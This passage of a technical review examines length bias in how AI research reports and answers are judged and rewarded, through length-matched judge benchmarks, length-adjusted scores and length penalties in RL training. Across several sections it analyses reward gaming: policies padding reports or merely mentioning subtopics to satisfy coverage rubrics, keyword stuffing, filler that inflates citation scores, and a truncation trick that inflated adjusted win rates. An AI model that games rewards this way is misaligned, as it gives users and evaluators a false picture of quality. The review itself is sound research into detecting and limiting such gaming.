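Two pairs of models changed places. GLM 5.2 overtook Qwen3.8 Max for first place, and Gemma 4 31B overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, which fell to last. GLM's one-point lead is doubtful because the lengths weren't equal: GLM overshot the target by 25% and wrote about 300 words more than Qwen3.8 Max. MiniMax also overshot, by 12%. Gemma fell 14% short, so extra words can't explain how it passed Qwen3.7 Plus.

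### The longest reports do not have the highest coverage

Report length varied much more when systems had no length target. The table shows nine of the 16 systems in *DRBench Pro*. They searched the live web and could write reports of any length for all 144 cases.

| System | Mean words | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 8,987 | 46.06% |
| o3 Deep Research | 5,298 | 49.45% |
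| Claude Opus 5 | 5,273 | 57.04% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4,447 | 47.80% |
| Qwen Deep Research | 4,076 | 35.16% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,091 | 36.53% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3,049 | 44.76% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1,732 | 50.98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,523 | 45.50% |

Across the nine systems, the rank correlation between mean length and coverage is only about 0.28. Perplexity's reports were more than five times as long as Grok's but scored 5 points lower. Reports from Claude Opus 5 and o3 Deep Research differed in length by only 25 words on average, yet Claude's scored 7.6 points higher.

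For the seven models in the Wikipedia framework, by contrast, the order by mean length over the full benchmark is the same as the order by coverage, apart from a tie between MiniMax and GLM. All seven had the same sources, tools and search limits. Under those conditions, a more capable model may find more relevant facts and need more words to report them, so length may be a by-product of better research.

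The same model can also score higher with shorter reports. Qwen3.8 Max averaged 2,302 words and scored 47.94% in the framework, compared with 3,091 words and 36.53% with its own web search. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher with longer reports in the LangChain system, where it ran many more searches. Its reports grew from 1,437 to 7,130 words, and its coverage rose from 45.43% to 57.11%.

One case resembles length inflation. On a question about Horn & Hardart, a chain of coin-operated restaurants, GLM 5.2 spent part of its effort revisiting sources and expanding the background. It wrote 2,214 words and scored 29%. DeepSeek V4 Flash used half as many tokens, wrote 1,372 words and scored 46%.

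### Judges and reports of nearly equal length

Comparing reports of about equal length tests the judge more than the reports. Length gives the judge little help in choosing between them, so its accuracy shows how well it can recognise other differences.

Liu and colleagues built DeepResearch RewardBench in this way, with the 10% limit on length differences. They also dropped groups with large differences in quality score, to keep the choices difficult. This left 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four, most with reports of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The small number of larger groups shows how quickly matching uses up data.

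They then tested 19 judges without a rubric. Eight were prompted language models, and most of the others were trained reward models. The table shows how often some of these judges picked the best report.

| Judge | Kind | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Prompted | 87.5% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 81.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 75.0% | 72.5% |
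| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Reward model | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| Pair-preference model (8B) | Reward model | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Random choice | – | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Seven of the eight prompted judges chose correctly on at least 75% of pairs, while no trained reward model got above 68.1%. The remaining prompted judge, a 7-billion-parameter model called Prometheus, scored 50.3%, so prompting alone isn't enough to make a model a good judge. Random guessing on 160 pairs would usually score between about 42% and 58%. The pair-preference model scored below that range, so it seems to reward something the benchmark penalises.

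DeepResearch RewardBench has no comparison set of reports with unequal lengths, so it can't show how much accuracy any judge lost when lengths were equal. The reward models may have done poorly because they depend on length. Singhal and colleagues had found reward models that scored long answers higher. But the models also had no special training on research reports, which could explain their poor results by itself.

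Prompted judges did much worse when they scored each report separately. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on pairs fell from 81.3% to 52.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 80.0% to 50.6%. Their scores clustered around 80 and 85, which produced many ties, and ties counted as wrong answers. This matters for training because coverage rewards usually score reports one at a time, though they also give the judge a rubric.

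The benchmark's correct answers also come largely from rubric-based judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. Three annotators checked each question's ranking. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the unresolved cases. A prompted judge might therefore look accurate partly because it scores reports similarly to the two models that supplied the answers. GPT-4.1, which had helped score some of the reports at an early stage, did best on pairs, but its much weaker result on groups of three suggests that this earlier role gave it no general advantage.

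Holding length equal also does not correct for superficial breadth. In the earlier ten-criterion example, nine thin paragraphs would still outscore four thorough discussions of the same total length. A fixed length could even strengthen the incentive to be shallow, because every sentence of explanation leaves less room for another subtopic.

### Subtracting the effect of length

The best-known adjustment comes from short chat answers. AlpacaEval is a test from 2023 in which a GPT-4 model compares an AI system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated how often a system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to past comparisons:

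*chance of winning = logistic(model term + b × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences) + instruction term)*

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term reflects the quality of the two systems, the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, and b is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so once the length difference is large, increasing it further has little effect. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set the length difference to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities.

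"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval: A Simple Way to Debias Automatic Evaluators" tests its length adjustment by prompting the same models for concise, ordinary and verbose answers. Before the adjustment, a GPT-4 preview model won 22.9%, 50.0% and 64.3% of comparisons, respectively. Afterward, it won 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that adjusting for length brought the scores closer to human preferences, though the human voters may themselves have favored longer answers.

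The method can also reward cheating. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The short answers nearly always lost, so the formula attributed the losses to their length and predicted a much higher win rate at normal length. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. A safeguard that limits the size of the length effect reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

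*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a related problem that can occur without cheating. To estimate how length affects a model's win rate, AlpacaEval needs both short and long answers from that model, but it doesn't check that it has them. If a model always writes long answers, its adjusted score is a guess about how its shorter answers would have done.

#### Ten models on clinical questions

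Researchers can avoid that gap by asking models for answers of the missing lengths. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did so with short clinical answers in Chinese, which a judge scored against criteria written by physicians. They gave 406 cases to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and asked for a concise but complete interpretation, an ordinary one and a detailed one.

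DeepSeek's median answer length rose from 506 characters in the concise version to 1,905 in the detailed version, and Qwen's rose from 824 to 2,519. Both models scored higher with longer answers, on cases that stated the clinical question and on laboratory reports that did not. The slopes for the two models on the two types of material ranged from 4.2 to 7.9 points per 1,000 characters on a 100-point scale and averaged 5.75.

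The researchers then applied this average to ten models on 1,217 cases. The reference length was the median length of the models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for cases with a stated question and 1,730 for laboratory reports. An answer with a safety-critical error scored zero whatever its length.

| Model | Mean characters | Raw score (rank) | Adjusted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
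| Baichuan-M4 | 1,261 | 52.6 (1) | 53.1 (1) |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 40.2 (2) | 38.5 (3) |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 39.7 (3) | 41.1 (2) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 35.9 (4) | 31.8 (7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 889 | 34.5 (5) | 37.1 (4) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,776 | 33.8 (6) | 31.9 (6) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,045 | 32.5 (7) | 34.1 (5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 1,594 | 30.7 (8) | 29.5 (9) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August) | 1,018 | 28.8 (9) | 30.0 (8) |
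| Spark X2 | 1,400 | 24.0 (10) | 24.2 (10) |

Doubao wrote the longest answers and fell the furthest, from fourth place to seventh. Baichuan kept a lead of about 12 points. On the laboratory reports alone, the order of the ten models didn't change.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that asking for more detail adds content as well as words. Their slope therefore includes credit that longer answers deserved. They also estimated the slope from two models and applied it to ten. On cases with a stated question, DeepSeek's slope was almost twice Qwen's, so a model with a different style could easily have a slope far from the average. They describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

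If researchers estimated the slope of score against length by adding text with no new information, they would measure the effect of padding alone. Such padding brought no detectable gain in the RubricAtlas experiments, so the slope there would be near zero and the adjusted scores would hardly differ from the raw ones. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on the kind of extra text researchers use to estimate it.

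#### OpenAI's health scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. OpenAI estimated the adjustment, which is linear, by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

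| Model | HealthBench, raw → adjusted (characters) | HealthBench Professional, raw → adjusted (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 → 51.4 (1,922) | 40.7 → 38.4 (2,775) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 52.1 → 55.0 (1,514) | 56.6 → 54.0 (2,894) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 50.7 → 53.3 (1,567) | 46.8 → 44.1 (2,920) |

The adjustment matters most when scores are close. OpenAI says that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in every health evaluation, but on HealthBench this is true only of the adjusted scores. Luna's raw score was 0.2 points lower, and adjusting for its shorter answers put it 1.9 points ahead. The adjusted result may be fair for users who value brevity, but Luna's answers did not meet more of the criteria.

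The rate also varies widely between tests. It is 3.92 points per 500 characters on a harder set of HealthBench questions but only 0.20 on the HealthBench Consensus set, so evaluators can't apply the rate from one benchmark to another.

Straight-line rates are even less suitable for full reports. Perplexity's average report in *DRBench Pro* would be roughly 55,000 characters long, and the HealthBench rate would deduct more than 300 points from its score out of 100. Taken literally, the formula would also give an empty answer a starting bonus of about 12 points. A correction for reports would need to flatten as length grows, for example by deducting a fixed number of points each time the length doubles.

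### How much of the advantage remains

These length corrections affect score differences between models less than they affect the gains a single model gets by writing more. Across the ten clinical models, the gap between the best and worst was 28.5 points before adjustment and 28.9 after. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional fell only from 15.9 points to 15.6.

Setting a common target length for full reports removed more of the score differences. Qwen3.8 Max led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12.3 points when its reports were 944 words longer, and by 5.2 points when the two models wrote within 41 words of each other, so about 43% of the lead survived. The gap between the highest and lowest of the seven models fell from 17.0 points to 10.9. This kind of percentage can't be calculated for length-matched reports because they have no length advantage to remove, but the better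 judges could still tell many of them apart.

Adjusting for length shrank score changes within a single model the most. The GPT-4 preview model gained 14.3 points on AlpacaEval by being verbose, but only 1.6 points after the adjustment. Claude 2.1 kept 5.0 of its 8.7 points. The method itself causes some of this shrinkage. If researchers estimate the effect of length on scores by making a model write more, subtracting that effect will remove most of the model's gain, whether or not the added text was useful.

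Training on a coverage reward is also a change within one model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a strong judge, and its HealthBench score rose by about 10 points while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. At OpenAI's rate for that benchmark, the extra length would account for about 8 of those points. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from different models and a different judge. Some of the 8 points probably reflect useful content, since judges who never saw the rubric also rated the longer answers as more complete.

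## Whether a length penalty in the reward is enough

A length penalty puts a deduction like the one in a length-adjusted score into the training reward, so it changes what the policy learns to write, not just how an evaluator ranks existing reports. If a coverage reward favors extra text, the obvious remedy is to subtract reward for length, but it is difficult to set a penalty that removes padding without also removing explanation.

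### What a price per word does

Consider adding one section to a report. Let w be the weight of a criterion the section might meet, p the chance that it does, and W the total weight of the rubric. On average, the section raises the reward by pw/W. If it has n words and each word costs c, it also lowers the reward by cn. The addition therefore pays whenever:

*p × w ÷ W > c × n*

The price that just stops it is pw ÷ (Wn), which is the expected gain per word.

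Suppose a rubric has 25 criteria worth 4 points each, and the designer deducts 0.5 points per 100 words. The table applies this penalty to four hypothetical additions.

| Addition | Words | Chance of meeting a new criterion | Expected gain | Cost | Price per 100 words that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background nobody asked for | 200 | 10% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Clear explanation of one subtopic | 400 | 90% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
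| Analysis connecting several subtopics | 1,200 | 60% | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| One-sentence mention of a subtopic | 15 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 13.3 |

The length penalty works as intended on the first two additions, removing the background and keeping the explanation. But it also removes the analysis, which is long and may not satisfy the judge. Any penalty large enough to remove the background removes the analysis too. The bare mention is so short that a penalty large enough to remove it would have removed everything else first.

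The designer could protect the analysis by giving its criterion more weight. At a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 words, it would need about 2.7 times the weight of each other criterion. This works only if the designer knows in advance which criteria need long answers.

The right penalty per word also depends on the number of criteria in the rubric. With 25 criteria, a section that is certain to meet one of them raises the reward if it is shorter than 800 words. With 306 criteria, the average in *DRBench Pro*, each is worth about a third of a point, and the same section must stay under about 65 words. Using the same penalty for every question would therefore be much harsher on questions with long rubrics.

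GRPO complicates a length penalty because its advantages don't reflect the size of the gap between rewards. If four reports tie on coverage and two are 100 words longer, even a tiny penalty pushes towards the shorter pair as strongly as a large one would. This is useful if all four reports are good, but if all four missed the point of the question, training still reinforces the shorter two.

### Ways to shape the penalty

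The simplest length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for every token. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* adds δ × (1 − length ÷ L) to the reward, where L is a reference length and δ sets the strength. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant δ cancels, leaving a penalty of δ ÷ L per token.

Another form leaves text free up to a limit and charges only for the excess:

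*penalty = price × max(0, length − limit)*

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind, which rises linearly above a token threshold, to train models on medical, writing and science questions. The penalty doesn't push short, careful answers to become even shorter, but it also doesn't discourage padding below the threshold. With a limit of 5,000 words, a model could add 2,000 words of background to a complete 3,000-word report without any deduction. The paper's main ablations remove parts of its rubric-generation system but keep the length penalty, so they don't show what the penalty contributes.

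A multiplier shrinks the reward by a percentage instead of subtracting points. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, train a model to rewrite search queries for a short-video service, and use:

*reward = base reward × min(25 ÷ length, 1)^0.05 × 0.98 if the text hits the cap*

A rewrite that reaches the 30-token cap loses about 2.9% of its reward, with about 0.9% due to its length and 2% due to hitting the cap.

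With an exponent of 0.05, the penalty is small. Above the target, making a text 10% longer increases the final reward if it raises the base reward by more than about 0.5%. For a report scoring 60, that is 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the value of one criterion on the 25-criterion rubric. A report ten times the target length would still keep 89% of its reward. The exponent that suits a 30-token query would therefore do little to limit the length of a research report, and a designer would need a much larger one.

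#### Comparing length with a reference

A tolerance band penalises texts that are too short as well as too long. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a model to imitate particular people in chats and Reddit discussions. They divide the length of the model's message by the length of the message that the person really wrote. For chats, a ratio between 0.6 and 1.4 costs nothing. Outside the band:

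*penalty = 0.40 × (0.6 − ratio) ÷ 0.6 if too short, or 0.20 × (ratio − 1.4) ÷ 1.4 if too long, up to 0.40*

The main reward runs from 0 to about 0.67. A message half the real length loses about 0.07, and one twice the real length loses about 0.09. The penalty reaches its maximum at 4.2 times the real length, so growth beyond that point adds no further penalty.

The band suits imitation because the real message shows how long the answer should be. However, a research question rarely comes with a report of the right length. An expert's report could serve as the reference, but a better-organised report might need half the words, and the band would penalise it for being short.

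The reference can also come from the policy's own answers. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, train a model to predict a shopper's next search query from recent behaviour. The model writes a short rationale before each query, and the penalty applies to the rationale. The same formula could apply to reports:

1. Sample several answers to the same question and set aside any that fall below a quality threshold.
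2. Set a budget equal to a low quantile of the remaining answers' lengths, so that it lies near the shorter of the acceptable answers.
3. Calculate *excess = max(0, length − budget) ÷ budget*.
4. Calculate *reward = quality × exp(−λ × excess)*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the group has fewer than two acceptable answers, or their lengths barely differ, length doesn't affect the reward. Hard questions therefore get longer budgets or no penalty, which avoids rewarding the shortest failure. The system also raises λ when answers keep exceeding their budgets and lowers it when they don't.

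This form of the penalty can still rank a worse report above a better one. With a budget of 3,000 words and λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers a 6,000-word report's score from 70 to 63.3, below a 3,000-word report that scores 65. The full version of the system therefore includes a check that weakens the penalty when it would reverse a clear difference in quality.

### Training with and without a penalty

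Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general chat prompts. For the chat prompts, a reward model gave each answer one overall score from −5 to 5, so this was not a coverage reward. When the smaller model was trained without a length penalty, its final answers to those prompts grew rapidly, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew together and the final answers stayed shorter. The comparison measured only length, so it can't show whether the shorter answers were better.

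Their penalty has two parts. One applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048. The other applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens and reaches its maximum at about 4,096. Each can remove about 2 points from the reward. The second part jumps from zero to about half a point when an answer goes from 1,024 to 1,025 tokens.

In another run, Zeng and colleagues trained only on the chat prompts, apparently with the penalty still in place. Both the reasoning and the answers began to get much longer after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. Length grew gradually when they mixed in mathematics and science, so the penalty alone was not enough to control it.

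The formula may let a model avoid part of the penalty in two ways. Longer reasoning reduces the first part, even if the reasoning is filler, and the second part stops rising once an answer is long enough. Zeng and colleagues don't test whether either caused the growth, but a designer could prevent both by penalizing all the text and letting the penalty keep rising with length.

In the audio study, a model answered questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Its written reasoning, not its final answer, grew without limit under the rubric reward. With the flat length penalty, the reasoning settled at a stable length. This result is more relevant to reports than most work on reasoning length because the rubric graded the reasoning itself. But unlike most research questions, each question had a known correct answer, and rewarding correct answers gave the model a reason to keep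 useful reasoning.

#### A cleaner test on search queries

Wen and colleagues trained their query rewriter twice on the same week of data, once with the length penalty and once without. They then tested both versions on the following week's data.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share reaching the 30-token cap | 82% | 38% |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
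| Relevance to videos that users clicked | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Relevance to clicked videos ÷ relevance to random videos | 11.38 | 11.83 |

The penalty made rewrites 17% shorter, and none of the quality measures fell. The reported reward rose, but it includes the penalty, so the increase could come almost entirely from fewer rewrites reaching the cap. A rewrite that reaches the cap loses 2.9%, so lowering the share that do from 82% to 38% would raise the average by about 1.3%, almost exactly the reported gain. The two relevance measures, which don't include the penalty, rose by 5% and 4%.

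The extra words probably did little good. The old rewrites tended to add phrases that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores for overlapping keywords, so these phrases raised the reward. This is a small-scale example of superficial breadth, and a mild penalty reduced it. However, search queries don't contain explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty would preserve the explanations in a report.

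### Caps can hide the problem

Wen and colleagues had already capped rewrites at 30 tokens before they added the penalty. Average length still rose slowly and the share of rewrites hitting the cap rose sharply, while the reward measures kept improving. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, so a rewrite cut off at the cap could receive as much reward as one that ended properly.

In any training run with a maximum length, including the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the length curve could look healthy only because most answers have reached the maximum and the average has leveled off. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many answers end at the limit as well as the average length.

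A cap of, say, 5,000 words also cuts off everything after that point, regardless of its value, and in a report that is often the comparison of options and the conclusion. A policy could learn to plan for the limit, but it could also learn to mention every subtopic early.

Wen and colleagues kept monitoring length after adding the penalty. Each week they train a new version of the rewriter and deploy it only if three reward measures improve and four stability measures stay within set bounds. Two of the stability measures are average length and the share of rewrites that hit the cap. Of 20 versions trained over five months, 16 passed. Three of the four rejected versions failed on stability and would have passed a check based only on reward.

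### Short answers can be concise or careless

A global length penalty treats all short answers alike, and *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* argues that this mixes up different cases. A rationale may be short because the shopper's intention is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query and ignored the evidence. A long rationale may repeat itself, or it may contain an inference that the prediction needs. The report also objects to exact target lengths, because a model that finishes early can repeat itself to reach the target.

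The researchers tested this by training the same starting model with different rewards. The table reports quality and failure rates for the predicted queries and length for the rationales.

| Reward | Quality | Unusable queries | Answers with a rationale | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
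| One global length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only on acceptable answers, fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Budget set within each group | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| Full system | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Under the global penalty, quality first reached 72.8% while the median rationale fell to 6 tokens. With more training, the rationales disappeared and quality fell below its starting point. Someone who evaluated the penalty only early in training would have recommended it and missed this decline.

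The final queries also read well, scoring 0.806 for expression, compared with 0.764 after training on quality alone. But their score for grounding in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.762 to 0.388. A judge that scored mainly for clear, concise writing would have rated the worse model higher.

Applying the penalty only to acceptable answers repaired most of the damage, and the full system produced better queries with much shorter rationales than training on quality alone. So a length penalty does not have to reduce quality. But the rationales were only a few dozen tokens long, and the same language model contributed to both the training reward and the quality scores. Shortening a rationale is also easier to justify than shortening a report, because the shopper never reads the rationale.

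### What a penalty would do to a research report

None of these comparisons involved training a model to write full research reports. They show that a penalty can restrain length on several other tasks, and that its effect depends on the details of the formula. Measuring the effect on reports would require training copies of the same agent with several penalty strengths, then plotting coverage and experts' ratings of the analysis against length. The ratings are needed because an agent can shorten its reports without losing coverage by replacing explanations with mentions.

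The same problem affects more careful penalties, such as group-based ones, which need a quality score to decide which answers are acceptable. If that score measures only coverage, the penalty will favour the shortest reports that mention enough points. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* itself warns that adding length pressure to a weak quality signal makes a model exploit that signal more efficiently.

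The ten-criterion example from the start shows how this could happen. Without a length penalty, the padded report scored 90 out of 100 and the focused one scored 50. If the penalty is 0.5 points per 100 words and the focused report uses 400 words on each of its four subtopics, it loses 8 points for its 1,600 words and ends with 42. The padded report can meet the tenth criterion by dropping its irrelevant background, and it can shrink each thin paragraph to a 15-word sentence. If the criteria require only a mention, it scores 100, loses less than 1 point for its 135 words, and ends with about 99. The penalty removes the length inflation but increases the shallow report's lead from 40 points to 57.

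## Whether penalties for padding and revised criteria work better

A per-word penalty applies equally to useful and useless sentences. A designer can instead penalise irrelevant or repeated material, or change the criteria so that padding earns less reward.

### Penalising irrelevant material directly

The most obvious approach is to list padding in the rubric as a fault. ResearchRubrics gives faults weights as low as −5, so one serious fault can cancel out the most important piece of content in a report. RIFL, a training method from the AdvancedIF project on instruction-following, adds a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Such a list takes work to write and covers only the faults its writers thought of.

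A general criterion such as "be concise" also has little effect on the score when a rubric has many criteria that check for specific content. Suppose a rubric has twenty such criteria plus "be concise", all equally weighted. A concise report that meets 12 of the 20 content criteria scores 13/21, or 62%. A report twice as long that meets 15 of them fails on conciseness but scores 15/21, or 71%. Conciseness would need more than three times the weight of each other criterion to put the shorter report ahead. But then a concise report that left out three essential findings could beat a longer one that included them.

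Some rubrics require both brevity and padding. Yang and colleagues print two examples from RubricHub, the collection used in much of the training evidence on short answers. The first is for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of its 16 criteria require a brief, focused answer. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses of each of two names for the condition. A doctor could answer the question in one sentence and fail most of the rubric. The second example is for a question about a simple probability when rolling a die. One criterion requires a concise explanation, and another requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings.

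Measuring padding as a share of the text avoids some of these problems. If 30 of a text's 40 sentences are necessary, its precision is 75%, and adding ten filler sentences lowers it to 60%. Under a yes-or-no criterion, a text that has already failed loses no more points for extra filler. Ryu and colleagues used such a share in the combined reward described earlier.

It is uncertain how well this would work for full reports. If 300 of a report's 400 sentences are necessary, adding ten filler sentences lowers its precision only from 75% to 73%. The judge would also have to decide whether each sentence is necessary, and it might count a sentence that connects two findings as filler. ScholarQA-CS2, the scientific-literature benchmark used to test DR Tulu, has a narrower measure called answer precision, which falls when paragraphs are irrelevant to the question, but repetition may not lower it.

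#### A citation reward that can pay for filler

Other parts of a reward can work against a padding penalty. DR Tulu and the agent in *DEEPRUBRIC* both write full reports, and both earn a separate reward for citations. For each claim, a judge scores whether the cited sources support it (recall) and whether they are relevant (precision), and the system combines the two:

*claim score = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)*

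A sentence that needs no citation, such as a transition or a summary of earlier points, automatically gets 1 for both. The system averages the scores over all claims. Suppose a report has ten factual claims with an average score of 0.7. Adding five filler sentences raises the average to 0.8 if the system counts each as a claim.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, that would add about 0.012 to a total reward from 0 to 1, while fully meeting one more of seven equally weighted criteria would add about 0.07. The incentive is small, but GRPO can respond to small differences in reward when reports otherwise score the same. It is unclear whether either agent learned to exploit it.

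### How DR Tulu revises its criteria

A designer can't anticipate every fault, so Shao and colleagues let the rubric change as DR Tulu trains:

1. Before training, the system searches for material on each question, and a language model writes starting criteria from the top ten results. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 questions already have a rubric and keep it. These starting criteria stay in force throughout.
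2. At each training step, the policy researches and answers each question in the batch eight times.
3. A language model compares the eight answers, the material behind them and the existing criteria. It can then propose up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a newly discovered fact, and negative ones penalise a fault.
4. The judge scores the answers against the starting criteria and the added ones, and GRPO updates the policy.
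5. The system deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers received the same mark. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the largest standard deviation.

A criterion's standard deviation is 0.5 if four of the eight answers meet it and 0.33 if seven do. A criterion that penalizes a fault found in only one answer therefore ranks below one that splits the group evenly, and may be dropped.

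The rule also deletes a criterion when every answer has the fault. If all eight reports contain padding, they get the same mark on a criterion against padding, so the rule deletes it. This doesn't affect the current training step, but the criterion will be missing later, when some reports might be less padded. Guan and colleagues, who train models on shorter answers, use a safer rule. They retire an added criterion only when every answer does well on it. If every answer does badly, they leave the criterion out of the current score but keep it in memory.

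In the survey-paper experiment mentioned earlier, Shao and colleagues began with one criterion, which required the paper to mention the work that introduced the technique it surveyed. When the system could add criteria, it began to penalise irrelevant Python code, and fewer papers contained any. This shows that a negative criterion can reduce irrelevant material, although the model had only one request to learn and didn't search for sources.

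#### What the revisions added

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on DeepResearch Bench, which tests general research reports, to 16.0 on ScholarQA-CS2. Revising the criteria accounted for only a small part of the improvement. In a separate comparison over 2,500 steps, a model trained with the starting criteria alone scored up to 2 points lower than one trained with revisions. The gap widened during training, so it might have grown further in a longer run.

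Guan and colleagues found even less benefit from revision by itself. With 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter policies, having an untrained model of the same size revise the criteria raised average scores by only 0.3 and 0.02 points, respectively, over fixed criteria. The full system, which also trains the policy to write criteria, scored 3.1 and 2.1 points higher than revision by the untrained model.

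The starting criteria mattered too. Shao and colleagues trained a model that initially averaged 54.7 for 500 steps on each of three kinds of fixed criteria. One general rubric for all questions raised the average to 54.8, criteria written without a search raised it to 55.6, and criteria based on a search raised it to 56.7. The search made criteria more specific. Of the criteria based on a search, 56% specified what the answer should state, compared with 22% of those written without one. The rest tended to name a topic to discuss, which a report can often satisfy with a brief mention.

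DR Tulu's evaluation measured relevance but not conciseness. Answer precision rose during reinforcement learning, but Shao and colleagues don't report it for training with fixed criteria, so the negative criteria may not have caused the rise. The base model with search tools already scored 92.1 out of 100, so there was little irrelevant material to remove.

### Whether faults return when a criterion disappears

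Deleting a criterion that every answer satisfies has no immediate effect, but it becomes a problem if a later answer repeats the fault that the criterion penalised. A permanent criterion would penalise that answer at once. DR Tulu's system can too, because it writes new criteria before scoring the answers, but only if the language model detects the fault and writes a criterion for it.

The system keeps a separate list of criteria for each question, so it can't rely on a criterion that remains only on another question's list. It made about 14.5 passes through its training questions in 4,000 steps, so roughly 275 steps passed between visits to the same question, and the policy could change considerably in that time.

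DR Tulu's citation reward offers a partial test. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing training. When they continued from the same checkpoint for another 650 steps with and without the reward, average benchmark scores were similar, at 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. But citations later got worse, and they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until the end.

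The citation scores fit this account. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives DR Tulu's citation recall on ScholarQA-CS2 as 76.1 at step 1,000 and 73.7 at step 1,900. Shao and colleagues report 71.6 for the finished model, even though the reward had returned by then. Meanwhile, the rubric score rose from 84.8 to 89.6 and then 92.4. According to *DEEPRUBRIC*, later versions of DR Tulu wrote longer answers with more claims, some without adequate support. The share of claims with proper support seems to have fallen, whereas the error rate in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers held steady.

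This is only an analogy for padding, because the researchers turned off the citation reward for every question at once. Still, it suggests that a fault can return hundreds of steps after its penalty is removed. A designer could guard against this by keeping general criteria against repetition and irrelevance fixed and changing only the question-specific ones.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count without writing any new ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organised", training will reinforce that habit on every question, whatever the summary contains. Their method ignores a random fraction of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three:

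*reward = weight of kept criteria met ÷ total weight of kept criteria*

The system rewards all 16 answers to a question on the same selection of criteria, which changes at the next step. If each answer had its own selection, one could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The method requires no extra judging, because the judge marks the whole rubric anyway and the system leaves some marks out of the reward.

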